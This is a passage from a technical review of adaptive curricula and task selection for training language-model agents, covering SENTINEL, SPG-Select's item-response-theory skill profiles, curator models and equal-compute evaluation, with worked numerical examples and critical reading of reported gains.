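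Old tasks were often too hard for the agent. In steps 31 to 45, it failed every attempt in 49.3% of the groups on tasks generated before training, compared with 23.3% for SENTINEL's generated tasks. The agent had mastered the easier pre-generated tasks, which then left the pool and were not replaced. Reusing an earlier run's tasks had a similar effect, because the agent met tasks from every stage of that run from the start. It failed every attempt in 42.7% of those groups. But Xue and colleagues found no measurable benefit from updating their curriculum after the first assessment. Neither test was large enough to establish whether updating the tasks helps.

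The frontier path alone came within one run of the full method, and its generated tasks had almost the same share of mixed groups (63.4% versus 63.9%). A developer could probably start without the other three paths and lose little. However, the agent failed every attempt in 32.2% of the groups on these tasks, compared with 24.9% in the full method, because it had no easier variants of the tasks it couldn't solve.

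For the untargeted tasks, Kimi-K3 started from 44 general descriptions of customer requests, such as replacing a damaged card, without seeing any of the agent's rollouts. SENTINEL trained on the original tasks and 78 generated ones, but passed three more runs than the agent trained with 486 untargeted tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the target of the tasks matters more than their number. A difference of three runs is weak evidence for this. The agent had also already seen solutions to most of the 486 tasks, because the demonstrations used for fine-tuning came from the same collection. This may be why 54.7% of the groups of attempts at these tasks contained only passes. Untargeted tasks that were new to the agent would have been a stronger baseline.

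## Household and shopping agents: hidden skills inferred from passes and failures

SENTINEL uses a second language model to read the agent's rollouts and describe each failure. SPG-Select, the method introduced in *What to Practice Next?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses only whether each attempt passed or failed. From these results, it estimates the agent's level on four unnamed hidden skills and then picks the next practice task from a fixed pool.

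Zhang and colleagues tested it in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent uses text commands to move around a house and do chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a customer's request and buys it. According to *G-Skill* (2026), a WebShop purchase is scored from 0 to 1 on how well the product, its features, the chosen options and the price match the request, and only a score of 1 counts as a success.

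The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Practice only adds to a store of written knowledge, which the agent consults on later tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried three memory systems:

- **SkillRL** stores short skills, such as checking where an object is before trying to pick it up. A language model writes new ones after failed attempts.
- **ExpeL** stores general insights and retrieves successful attempts at similar tasks.
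- **Shared Reflexion** stores plans for avoiding earlier mistakes and makes them available on other tasks.

There is no GRPO update, so mixed groups don't matter. The agent attempts each chosen task once, and even a failure can produce a useful lesson.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that researchers developed in the 1950s and 1960s for scoring exams. It estimates the student's ability and the difficulty of each question together, so 60% on a hard exam can indicate more ability than 60% on an easy one, a difference that a plain percentage hides. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is sigmoid(θ − b), where θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering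 correctly, which rises to 73% if ability is higher by 1.

The multidimensional form has several skills instead of one ability. SPG-Select uses the formula

p = sigmoid(a·s − d).

Here, s lists the agent's level on each skill (from 0 to 1), a lists how strongly the task depends on each skill, and d is the task's difficulty. The product a·s multiplies each skill level by how strongly the task depends on that skill, then adds up the results.

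A simplified example with two skills shows how one result changes the profile. Each skill is either low (0.2) or high (0.8), and all four combinations are equally likely at first, so the profile starts at 0.5 for both skills. The agent attempts a task with demands a = (4, 1) and difficulty d = 2.5. If both skills are high, a·s is 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 = 4, and the agent passes with probability sigmoid(4 − 2.5), or 82%.

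After the agent passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each combination of skills by the chance that an agent with those skills would pass, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Chance of passing | Probability before | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 82% | 25% | 41% |
| High | Low | 71% | 25% | 36% |
| Low | High | 29% | 25% | 14% |
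| Low | Low | 18% | 25% | 9% |

The estimates rise from 0.5 to 0.659 for skill 1 and to 0.532 for skill 2. Skill 1's estimate rises more because the task depends on that skill four times as strongly. A failure would have lowered the estimates by the same amounts, to 0.341 and 0.468. The real method allows every level between 0 and 1. After each result, it also lets the skills drift slightly at random, since practice may have changed them.

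### From the profile to the next task

SPG-Select gives each skill a weight that grows with the gap between its level, s, and a perfect level of 1. The software divides each gap by 0.1, takes the exponential and scales the results to add up to 1, which gives the weights softmax((1 − s)/0.1). In the example profile, skill 1 gets a weight of 22% and skill 2 gets 78%. Unlike the fixed targets in EE-MCP, the target of 1 cancels out in the scaling, so only the differences between skill levels affect the weights. An agent with a level of 0.9 on every skill gets the same equal weights as one with 0.1 on every skill.

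The software then predicts how an attempt at each task in the pool would change the profile. A small neural network turns the task's description and the current profile into 16 numbers, and a linear regression on recent attempts uses these numbers to predict the change in each skill. Suppose it predicts that task A would raise skill 1 by 0.04 and task B would raise skill 2 by 0.02. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives 0.009 for A and 0.016 for B, so B scores higher even though its predicted change is half as large.

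If a method always chose the task with the highest prediction, it might never correct a prediction that was too low. SPG-Select therefore adds an uncertainty bonus, which is larger for tasks that differ from those the agent has tried recently. In the simplest case, where the agent repeats one task and its 16 numbers form a vector of length 1, the bonus after n attempts is proportional to 1/√(n + 1), so it falls to half its initial value after three attempts and a third after eight. With the weights in the example, the bonus starts at 0.08, about five times the score of task B, so it would determine the first few choices.

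The regression's data also go out of date, because the agent's stored knowledge keeps changing. Every 50 rounds, SPG-Select deletes these data and restarts the regression, but keeps the profile, the neural network and the agent's memory. Practice began with a warm-up of 56 attempts at randomly chosen tasks on ALFWorld and 400 on WebShop. SPG-Select then chose another 84 tasks on ALFWorld and 600 on WebShop, so the regression restarted only once in the ALFWorld runs.

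### Other ways to try uncertain tasks

Methods that train the model's weights also have to balance tasks that look good against tasks about which little is known. *DUMP* (2025) also uses an uncertainty bonus, but uses it to divide training among whole collections of problems. Koyluoglu's method uses Thompson sampling, which has a similar effect without a separate bonus. *BOTS* (2025) applies Thompson sampling to single tasks. It draws a random success rate for each task from the range that fits the results so far, then picks the tasks whose draws are closest to a target.

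Suppose the target success rate is 50% and all success rates were equally plausible at first. After the agent fails a task twice, the success rate drawn for that task still has a 15% chance of falling between 40% and 60%. After 20 failures, the chance is about one in 46,000. The agent therefore gets another try at a task that may only have looked too hard, but rarely wastes time on one that has proved too hard.

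*Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses Thompson sampling to move down a tree of task groups, from broad groups to single problems. *PAC* (2026) starts with uniform sampling, because adapting to the first few results would mostly amplify noise.

### A rise in the estimate is not measured learning

Zhang and colleagues call the change in the profile "surrogate progress", meaning a change in the estimate of the agent's skills rather than a measured improvement. The software calculates it from the result of an attempt, before the agent has stored any lesson from that attempt. In the example, the estimate for skill 1 rose by 0.159 after one pass, although the agent had not yet learned anything from it.

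In the same example, the agent had a 50% chance of passing. A pass would raise the estimate of skill 1 by 0.159 and a failure would lower it by 0.159, so the expected change was zero. If the statistical model is correct, the same is true of every task, apart from a small drift that doesn't depend on the task. One task can therefore earn a higher average reward than another only when the agent's results differ from the model's predictions. This may happen because the agent has improved since the last estimate, or because the model overestimated the task's difficulty, in which case an easy task looks like productive practice.

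Such errors are likely because the model has so little data. It needs five numbers for each task: four demands and a difficulty. An exam board can estimate a question's difficulty from the answers of many students, but SPG-Select has results from only one agent. In the WebShop warm-up, the agent attempts 400 of the 1,000 tasks once each, and the software predicts the numbers for the other 600 from their descriptions.

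Another problem is that SkillRL writes new skills after failed attempts, but a failure normally lowers the capability profile. A failed attempt that leads to a valuable lesson therefore counts against its task, and any later benefit is credited to the tasks that the lesson helps the agent solve.

Zhang and colleagues compared the reward with changes in the agent's running success rate during practice. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.88 across the six combinations of memory system and benchmark, and two were close to zero. Even the high correlations are weak evidence of learning, because the same pass or failure affects both quantities. They also tested the agent on separate ALFWorld tasks before and after a single update to its SkillRL memory. The success rate rose in 36 of 50 such experiments and stayed the same in the other 14. This is better evidence that practice helps, but the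 reward was positive in all 50 experiments, so they can't show whether practice with a low or negative reward would have helped less.

The paper also proves a bound on regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best task. The reward is surrogate progress, so the bound doesn't limit how much real learning the agent misses. One term in the bound covers the loss from restarting the regression, and another covers the loss from predictions becoming outdated between restarts. If the relationship between tasks and profile changes shifts by a total of V over T rounds, a well-chosen restart period keeps the total loss to roughly T^(3/4) × V^(1/4), ignoring other factors. The average loss per round is then guaranteed to shrink only if V grows more slowly than T. The proof assumes that the expected changes are an exact linear function of the 16 numbers. It also requires the size of the uncertainty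 bonus to follow a formula, but the experiments used a fixed coefficient of 0.1, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### Do the hidden skills mean anything?

SPG-Select's formula adds the skills together, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. That assumption is doubtful for tasks with several necessary steps. To deliver a hot mug, an agent must both find the mug and work the microwave. If it has a 95% chance of doing the first and a 10% chance of doing the second, it succeeds 9.5% of the time. Adding the same two skill levels inside one sigmoid gives 68%.

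Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, compared the two approaches using eleven language models' results on 1,040 planning problems. Assuming two skills whose probabilities multiply gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. Assuming two skills that add up gave predictions hardly better than assuming one skill. The first of the two skills involved working out the effects of single actions, and the second involved working out which situations are reachable. Larger models were better at the first but not the second, so a single planning score would have hidden the lack of progress on the second.

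A second run of the same method might not find the same skills. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillEval* with the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions. They repeatedly trained an existing method that uses unlabelled skills, then compared the models' levels on each skill between runs. The average correlation was about zero, and only 0.10 to 0.43 after they rotated the results of one run to match another as closely as possible. Their own method, which starts from 100 named skills and a fixed list of which questions need which skills, had an average correlation of 0.96.

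The unlabelled method had at least 232 skills, so SPG-Select's four may be more stable. These four also keep the same meaning within a run, because the software fixes each task's demands after the warm-up. But another warm-up could divide the agent's ability differently, which would change the gaps and the tasks that SPG-Select chooses.

Arda and colleagues also found a way to build a profile from fewer results. They chose each new question by multiplying its learnability by the number of skills it needs, because a result the software can't predict reveals more about the model. Twenty answers chosen this way predicted benchmark scores about as well as 100 random ones. Estimating individual skills needed more answers. Even after 100 chosen answers, the skill estimates had an average correlation of only 0.53 with estimates based on all 7,618 available answers.

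### Gains over uniform sampling

Zhang and colleagues compared SPG-Select with uniform sampling from the same pool, giving both methods the same warm-up and number of attempts. They then froze the agent's memory and gave it one attempt at each of 134 held-out ALFWorld tasks or 500 held-out WebShop tasks. The table shows mean success rates over three random seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds.

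| Benchmark | Memory system | Uniform sampling | SPG-Select | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | SkillRL | 57.71% ± 4.97 | 59.20% ± 0.43 | 1.49 points |
| ALFWorld | ExpeL | 26.12% ± 3.73 | 39.30% ± 4.97 | 13.18 points |
| ALFWorld | Shared Reflexion | 30.10% ± 4.97 | 36.32% ± 3.02 | 6.22 points |
| WebShop | SkillRL | 34.67% ± 1.33 | 36.60% ± 1.06 | 1.93 points |
| WebShop | ExpeL | 19.27% ± 1.80 | 20.20% ± 2.23 | 0.93 points |
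| WebShop | Shared Reflexion | 18.27% ± 6.20 | 21.40% ± 0.53 | 3.13 points |

The gain with ExpeL on ALFWorld is about 3.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. The other five gains are each less than two standard errors, and the smallest gain on ALFWorld is two tasks. But all six are positive, so some advantage is likely. A variant that keeps a sliding window of recent attempts instead of restarting beat uniform sampling in five of the six comparisons.

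The choice of practice tasks probably matters less than how the agent learns from them. The original *SkillRL* (2026) also trains the model's weights with GRPO, and *Skill1* (2026) lists SkillRL's success rates as 89.9% on ALFWorld and 72.7% on WebShop. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who started from a model trained this way but changed other parts of the set-up.

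With ExpeL on WebShop, SPG-Select raised the success rate but lowered the mean score by 8.8 points, from 56.0% under uniform sampling to 47.2%. Since every success scores 100%, the average score of unsuccessful attempts must have fallen from about 45% to about 34%. SPG-Select can't detect this decline because it counts a nearly correct purchase and no purchase as the same failure. The agent may have searched longer without buying anything. In the only seed for which Zhang and colleagues report language model calls, it made about 22% more calls during the test than the agent trained with uniform sampling. With the other two memory systems, the mean score rose by 2.4 and 8.6 points.

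### Which parts of the method helped?

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of SPG-Select one at a time. The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for a single seed.

| Version | SkillRL | ExpeL | Shared Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% | 41.8% | 39.6% |
| Equal weight for every skill | 56.7% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| No uncertainty bonus | 52.2% | 36.6% | 35.1% |
| One skill instead of four | 56.7% | 33.6% | 29.9% |
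| No restart | 53.0% | 41.0% | 32.1% |
| Uniform sampling | 52.2% | 26.1% | 27.6% |

Without gap weighting, the success rate fell by 2.2, 1.5 and 18.7 points. The first two drops amount to only three and two tasks. The third is 25 tasks, but that version also did worse than uniform sampling, so the drop may partly reflect an unlucky run. Removing the uncertainty bonus had a more consistent effect, lowering the success rate by 4.5 to 6.7 points. On WebShop, results fell by 1.2 to 3.2 points without gap weighting and by 2.4 to 5.0 points without the bonus. Trying unfamiliar tasks may therefore have helped at least as much as aiming at weak skills.

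With each of the three memory systems, the full SPG-Select method beat uniform sampling by more on this seed than on average. With SkillRL, the margin was 6.7 points on this seed and 1.5 on average. The apparent benefit of restarting is also hard to trust, because on ALFWorld it comes from deleting the regression's data once, after round 50. The experiments included no comparison with a simpler rule, such as choosing tasks by learnability, so they can't show whether the hidden skills are worth the added complexity.

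### Skills specified by an expert

In *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network*, Hsiao, Roberts and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and had an expert specify the skills. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the variables are the agent's skills, the features of the environment and success at each goal. Unlike in SPG-Select, training changes the agent's weights.

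In the DoorKey environment, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid. Fetching a nearby key requires level 1 in both moving and picking things up, while a distant key requires level 2 in moving. The agent succeeds with a high probability, 1 − λ, if it meets every requirement, but only with probability λ if it misses even one, so a strong skill can't make up for a missing one. The software finds the skill levels that best explain recent rollouts, then uses them to predict success in environments the agent has never tried.

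Hsiao and colleagues choose tasks by the squared change in the estimated success rate since the previous round, which they call expected improvement. Suppose the estimate rises from 20% to 50% on one task and falls from 60% to 50% on another. The squared changes are 0.09 and 0.01, which would give the first task 90% of the practice. The method averages this share with the previous one to avoid sudden shifts, so if the tasks had equal shares before, the first now gets 70%. Despite the measure's name, a fall counts as much as an equal rise, which gives the agent practice on skills it may be forgetting. As in SPG-Select, a change in the estimate may come from noise.

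They compared this curriculum with uniform sampling, with training without a curriculum, and with an "anti-curriculum" that favours the tasks whose estimates have changed least. There were three test environments:

- **DoorKey.** All agents eventually did well on the hardest layout, though the curriculum gave a faster start. When Hsiao and colleagues moved the agents to a much larger grid, those trained with the curriculum succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 82% for those trained without one.
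- **BipedalWalker.** A two-legged robot had to cross ground with pits, stumps and stairs. It lost 100 points for falling, so an untrained robot could do fairly well by standing still. Agents trained with the curriculum got past this stage and reached a positive reward on every type of obstacle, while agents trained without one did not reach it on any. Uniform sampling fell in between. Results with the curriculum varied much more between runs, which Hsiao and colleagues attribute partly to an approximate search for the best tasks.
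- **A robot arm opening a door.** Without a curriculum, the arm learned to reach for the handle but not to move the door. On a heavier door than any used in training, agents with the curriculum earned a reward of 240, compared with 150 without it.

The figures for the larger grid and the heavier door compare the curriculum with no curriculum, so some of the advantage may come simply from practising on varied tasks. BipedalWalker is better evidence that the choice of tasks matters, because uniform sampling also provided varied practice there. The result also depended on the expert, who had to decide in advance that crossing the obstacles takes moving, climbing, jumping, balancing and descending. Listing the skills is feasible for a walking robot with five types of terrain feature, but much harder for an agent that must handle any request a shopper might make.

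## Whether targeted tasks beat random ones

Hsiao and colleagues tested some of their agents against uniform sampling and others only against training without a curriculum. For other methods too, only comparisons with uniform sampling or with untargeted generated tasks isolate the effect of targeting. Almost any practice would improve an agent, so comparing a targeted agent with itself before the extra training doesn't show that targeting helped. Training a control agent for equally long on a fixed pool of tasks removes the effect of extra practice but not of novelty, because only the targeted agent gets new tasks. To remove both effects, the same generator has to write equally many tasks for both agents and use the profile for only one of them. For methods that select tasks instead of writing them, the matching control is uniform sampling from the same pool.

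The table gives each method's lead over each type of control, in percentage points unless the row lists another unit. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Method | No further training | More training on a fixed pool | Untargeted generated tasks | Uniform sampling from the same pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree, MATH | 3.7 | – | 2.2 | – |
| DataEnvGym, error list | 4.6 | – | 3.5 | – |
| SwS | – | 2.5 to 10.0 | – | Better, no figure |
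| EE-MCP | −10.0 to 17.8 | – | – | – |
| ACuRL | 9.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 | – |
| Trace2World | 12.4 | 8.9 | 4.2 | – |
| WebRL | 21.8 | About 8 to 10 | – | – |
| TRACE, τ²-Bench | 15.3 | 10.4 | 9.8 | – |
| SENTINEL, banking | 12.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 to 5.0 | – |
| EnvGen, game score | – | 5.8 | 2.3 | – |
| DiCode, game reward | – | 7.0 | 7.5 | – |
| Sampling for learnability, three games | – | – | – | 2 to 16 |
| SPG-Select | – | – | – | 0.9 to 13.2 |

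The lead of targeted tasks usually shrinks as the control gets stricter. Trace2World's lead falls from 12.4 points to 4.2. Of the two controls Wang and colleagues ran for SENTINEL, the lead is smaller over the agent that also trained without the original training tasks. TRACE's 9.8-point lead is hard to compare with the rest because the general-purpose environments that Kang and colleagues used as a control lacked the benchmark's tools. Excluding TRACE and the games, targeted tasks lead untargeted generated tasks by 2 to 5 points, which is a fifth to three quarters of the gain over no further training.

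These leads may be too high, because each team tested its own method. When Gupta and colleagues tested EvalTree independently, its average lead over untargeted generation was 0.7 points. Results against uniform sampling vary more. Five of the six leads that Zhang and colleagues found for SPG-Select are within two standard errors of zero.

### Fixed orderings against random order

Most of these methods change both which tasks the agent practises and when. To test the effect of order, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, gave models the same number of training updates on the same types of problem and varied how the difficulty changed over time. They used six open models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and three types of synthetic problem:

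- **Chains.** Each sentence links one person's number of objects to the previous person's, and difficulty is the number of steps.
- **Lists.** The model combines several quantities in a single step, and difficulty is the number of quantities.
- **Knights and knaves.** The model works out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth, and difficulty is the number of characters.

The models trained on lower difficulty levels, and their tests included higher ones. For chains, training problems had 1 to 5 steps and the harder test problems had 6 to 18. Random order drew from all the training levels throughout. The other orders moved up one level at a time, moved down one level at a time, started with the easiest level and gradually added harder ones, or started with the hardest and gradually added easier ones.

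The table shows accuracy on the longest test problems after GRPO. These problems are chains of at least 11 steps and lists of at least 16 quantities. "Easy to hard" means moving up one level at a time.

| Problem and model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, Llama 3.2 1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chains, Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Chains, Qwen3 0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
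| Chains, Qwen3 1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Lists, Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Lists, Llama 3.2 3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Lists, Qwen3 0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

The differences between the two orders ranged from −2 to +2 points and averaged zero. The other orders had no consistent advantage either, and supervised fine-tuning gave the same result. On the list and knights-and-knaves problems, fine-tuning in any order left some models worse at the harder problems than before training.

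A random mixture contains easy problems from the start, which may be all the help a model needs. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 59% of the lists with up to six quantities but only 4% of those with ten. After training, it solved 94% of the lists with ten quantities under either training order. Mordig and colleagues note that their schedules ignored the model's results, so adaptive ones could do better. They also note that they compared final accuracy, so a curriculum could still have made learning faster.

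*RAG-RL* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) also found that adding easy examples helped, but the evidence for putting them first was inconclusive. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from a set of passages and cite the relevant ones, and made questions easier by removing irrelevant passages. On the MuSiQue benchmark, a combined F1 score for answers and citations was 46.2 when every training question had the full set of passages, 51.1 when the number of irrelevant passages rose gradually, and 54.5 when half the questions were at the easiest level and half at the hardest.

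In the same experiments, the team targeted failures directly by training one model only on questions that the original model had failed, all with the full set of passages. This lowered the combined score by 1.7 points on two benchmarks and by 3.0 on another, compared with training on unselected questions of the same kind. Training only on questions the original model could answer made almost no difference. Each training set held up to 5,000 questions, so differences in size may explain part of the loss.

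### When practice at one level helps another

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found that a different training schedule worked best on each of three tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles, school mathematics problems and programming exercises, using the same amount of data for every schedule. Their mixed schedule moves from easy to hard but replaces half of the examples at each stage with random ones.

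| Schedule | Sudoku | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Mixed | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Adaptive | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

Among the fixed schedules, only the Sudoku result is clearly more than noise. Easy-to-hard and random order differed by 4.1 points on a test of 1,000 puzzles, which is about 2.4 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent samples. The other tests had 200 problems each. In programming, random order beat easy-to-hard by about five problems, or half a standard error.

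Ding and Ye explain the pattern by how much practice at one level of difficulty helps at another. Let g_i be the gradient of the model's error on level i. A small training step on level j reduces the error on level i by an amount proportional to the product g_i·g_j, while a step on level i itself reduces it in proportion to g_i·g_i. They call the ratio relative transfer:

(g_i · g_j) / (g_i · g_i).

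For a model with two parameters, suppose g_i is (2, 0) and g_j is (1, 1). The ratio is 2/4, so practice on level j helps level i half as much as direct practice would. A negative ratio means practice on level j makes the model worse at level i.

Training on the hardest Sudoku puzzles transferred strongly to the easier ones, so a model could finish on hard puzzles without getting worse at the rest. Transfer was much weaker in school mathematics and programming, where an easy-to-hard schedule that ends on hard problems risks undoing what the model learned earlier. The adaptive schedule estimates the transfer ratios every 25 steps from eight examples per level. It gives more practice to the current level when transfer is strong, and otherwise returns to the levels that benefit least.

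This schedule did best on all three tasks, although its lead over random order in programming was only two or three problems. It also beat the best fixed schedule with three larger models on Sudoku and school mathematics. Most of those leads were between 2 and 6 points, but with Llama 3.2 3B the score in school mathematics rose from 67.3% to 87.5%. The profile here consists of gradients, which can show whether the model still needs to practise what it has already learned. Success rates can't show this.

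### A second model that selects the problems

In *ACTOR-CURATOR*, Gu, Light and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the curator, to choose mathematics and logic problems for a larger one. At each step, the software draws 2,048 candidates at random from a pool of 12,000 or 30,000 problems. The curator scores them, and the software samples 256 for training based on the scores, with eight rollouts each.

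The curator learns from an estimate of how much each problem's success rate has just improved. Suppose the model tries a problem twice and passes once. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 for the pass and −0.5 for the fail. If the update makes the passing answer 1.2 times as likely as before and the failing one 0.9 times, the estimated improvement is (1.2 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5)/2 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. The estimate needs no new rollouts, only the updated model's probabilities for its old answers, so it takes far less compute than testing an agent before and after practice. However, it is noisy and leaves out any benefit to other problems.

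Gu and colleagues compared the curator with uniform sampling and two adaptive methods:

- **SEC** (self-evolving curriculum) divides the problems into categories, such as levels of difficulty. For each category it keeps a running average of the size of the advantages, which is largest when the model passes half of its attempts. It favours the categories with high averages and draws problems at random within them.
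- **PCL** (prompt curriculum learning) trains a second network to predict the success rate on each problem from its text. It then selects the candidates with predictions closest to 50%.

The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's best score within the first 100 training steps. In Countdown, the model must find a calculation that reaches a given number. Zebra is a logic puzzle, and ARC-1D tests whether the model can infer a rule from examples.

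| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | SEC | PCL | Curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7% | 58.9% | 57.2% | 62.1% |
| Zebra | 35.1% | 36.0% | 34.1% | 37.6% |
| ARC-1D | 26.7% | 27.9% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| MATH500 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

With Llama 3.2 3B, the curator beat uniform sampling on all five benchmarks, bringing its total to nine wins in ten comparisons. SEC and PCL each beat uniform sampling in only four of the ten. Preferring tasks with success rates near 50% therefore did not reliably improve on random choice, even though the theory of GRPO supports it. The curator may do better because it measures what an update achieved, while SEC and PCL only check for conditions in which an update should work.

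Some of the leads are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the curator leads by two problems with Qwen and one with Llama. Gu and colleagues tested every ten steps and reported the best result, which favours methods with erratic scores. They also reported no error margins. The lead of nearly 10 points on ARC-1D is harder to dismiss, especially since the lead with Llama was 7.6 points. The curator also moved from easier to harder problems during training without being instructed to.

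### Practising for a goal the agent has never reached

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, studied how training on one task affects others, which the curator's estimate leaves out. Their agents pursued 256 goals in Craftax, the survival game that DiCode also used. In one set of experiments, only performance on one target goal counted, and the agent could practice on the other 255.

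Several earlier curricula choose tasks by learning progress, which can mislead. It works as a guide if all tasks are equally important, practice on one task doesn't affect performance on others, and practice doesn't change how fast the agent will learn later. None of these conditions holds when an agent has to collect stone before it can place a furnace. Collecting stone has no value of its own if only the furnace counts. The furnace task shows no progress until the agent first succeeds, so learning progress gives no reason to choose either task.

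Before training, Pappalardo and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the goals and the agent, and it estimated which goals would make others easier to learn. During training, the software multiplied the agent's recent progress on each goal by the sum of the goal's importance and its estimated benefit to unsolved goals. A second estimate identified goals the agent was probably ready to learn because it had mastered related ones, such as collecting 64 pieces of wood after learning to collect 32.

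The table shows mean success rates on three targets after about 1.5 billion game steps, over five random seeds.

| Training | Enter the dungeon | Have 64 wood | Place a furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target goal only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning progress | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| With the language model's estimates | 44% | 17% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, learning progress reached a similar final success rate more slowly. Training on the target alone, which puts the whole budget into the largest capability gap, again failed completely.

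The learning-progress control was weak in this experiment, however, because it attached no importance to the other goals. It could only raise or lower the share of practice on the target and had to choose among the rest at random. A better control shuffled the goals' names in the language model's map of which goals help which. This keeps the method intact but makes its targeting arbitrary. The evaluations of EvalTree and TRACE lacked this kind of test. The shuffled map kept some of the benefit, but in the runs that succeeded on the dungeon and the furnace, it happened to give high priority to real prerequisites, such as getting a wooden pickaxe.

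When all 256 goals counted equally, choosing goals by learning progress beat both uniform sampling and a preference for intermediate difficulty. The language model's estimates sped up early learning but left the final results about the same, except for an agent that could reuse behaviour it had learned for other goals. That agent succeeded in 31.3% of attempts across all the goals, compared with 25.5% for learning progress alone.

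### Why the findings can coexist

The schedules in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* moved to the next level after a set number of updates, whether or not the model had mastered the current one. The curator and the Craftax curriculum adapted to the model's results. Because these are different interventions, the failure of a fixed schedule is no evidence against adaptive curricula, and sorting a dataset by difficulty once isn't justified by their success.

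The task pool matters even more because it limits how much selection can help. If a share u of randomly chosen tasks produces mixed groups, perfect selection can multiply the number of mixed groups by at most 1/u. In Koyluoglu's mathematics pool, u was about one half, so the limit is about 2. Selection can help far more in a pool like Rutherford and colleagues' robot simulation, where nearly every random level was either one the student had already mastered or one it had no chance on. Most of the Craftax goals were also out of reach, but even the smallest Llama model solved between 39% and 95% of the chain problems at each training level before training.

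The studies also measured different stages of training. Gu and colleagues looked at the first 100 steps, where faster learning appears as a higher score, while Mordig and colleagues looked at the end, when a slower method may have caught up. The Craftax agents without reusable behaviours showed both results in one experiment, with an early lead that later disappeared. A curriculum can therefore save a developer money by speeding up training, even if it doesn't produce a better agent.

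### Counting the full cost

Any saving from targeted tasks has to outweigh the work of generating them. After every 128 rollouts in banking, SENTINEL used Kimi-K3 to analyse the agent's results and try to write four new tasks. By step 45, about a third of these attempts had contributed nothing to the agent's training.

In banking, the share of mixed groups was about 1.06 times as high with SENTINEL as with training on the fixed pool. If diagnosis and task writing add more than about 6% to the cost of training, the fixed pool produces more mixed groups for the same money. The break-even point is 13% in retail and 32% in airline. SENTINEL could still work better with fewer mixed groups if its tasks teach more relevant skills, but a fair test would have to show that they do.

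With SENTINEL, the training software discarded 18.0% of all rollout groups because they carried too little signal, compared with 32.1% when the agent reused tasks from an earlier run and more than half when the tasks were untargeted. The agent with untargeted tasks therefore had to attempt more than twice as many groups as it used. Comparing the two at an equal number of training steps understates SENTINEL's lead per rollout, leaving out the cost of running Kimi-K3.

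TRACE also seems to use rollouts efficiently. Its pass rate on τ²-Bench rose steadily throughout 5,120 rollouts, while direct GRPO's dropped to 35.4% after 3,840 and recovered only slightly. According to Kang and colleagues, TRACE surpassed its best competitors with less than a quarter of the rollouts, and one analysis of the agent's failures took about five minutes. A complete account would also include the rollouts used for that analysis, the rollouts used to test each environment's difficulty, and the language model's work in writing each environment.

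Gu and colleagues put the curator's overhead at about 9% of training time, but their detailed measurements range from 9% to 19%. On ARC-1D with Qwen, the curator made each step take 17% longer, and training reached the same accuracy with a 24% speed-up in steps. If that means 24% fewer steps, training time falls by only about 11%. DiCode had far more overhead, taking more than three times as long as ordinary training.

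In an equal-compute test, the targeted agent and the control would get the same total compute, including every language-model call, failed task and discarded rollout. The control would use the compute it saved on diagnosis for extra training. If the tasks were generated, both agents would need the same generator, tools and checks, and tasks with the same mix of success rates. The control's generator would receive a profile with the skill names shuffled, so that only the match between tasks and weaknesses differed. The developer would fix the stopping point in advance, repeat the whole training process with several seeds, and test both agents on held-out tasks. Testing at several compute budgets would help distinguish faster learning from a better final agent.

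Such a test would also have to be large. At success rates near 50%, each agent would need about 2,200 independent test attempts for a 3-point lead to equal two standard errors. SENTINEL's banking test had 120 attempts on 40 tasks.

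## How a curriculum narrows toward what its evaluator can score

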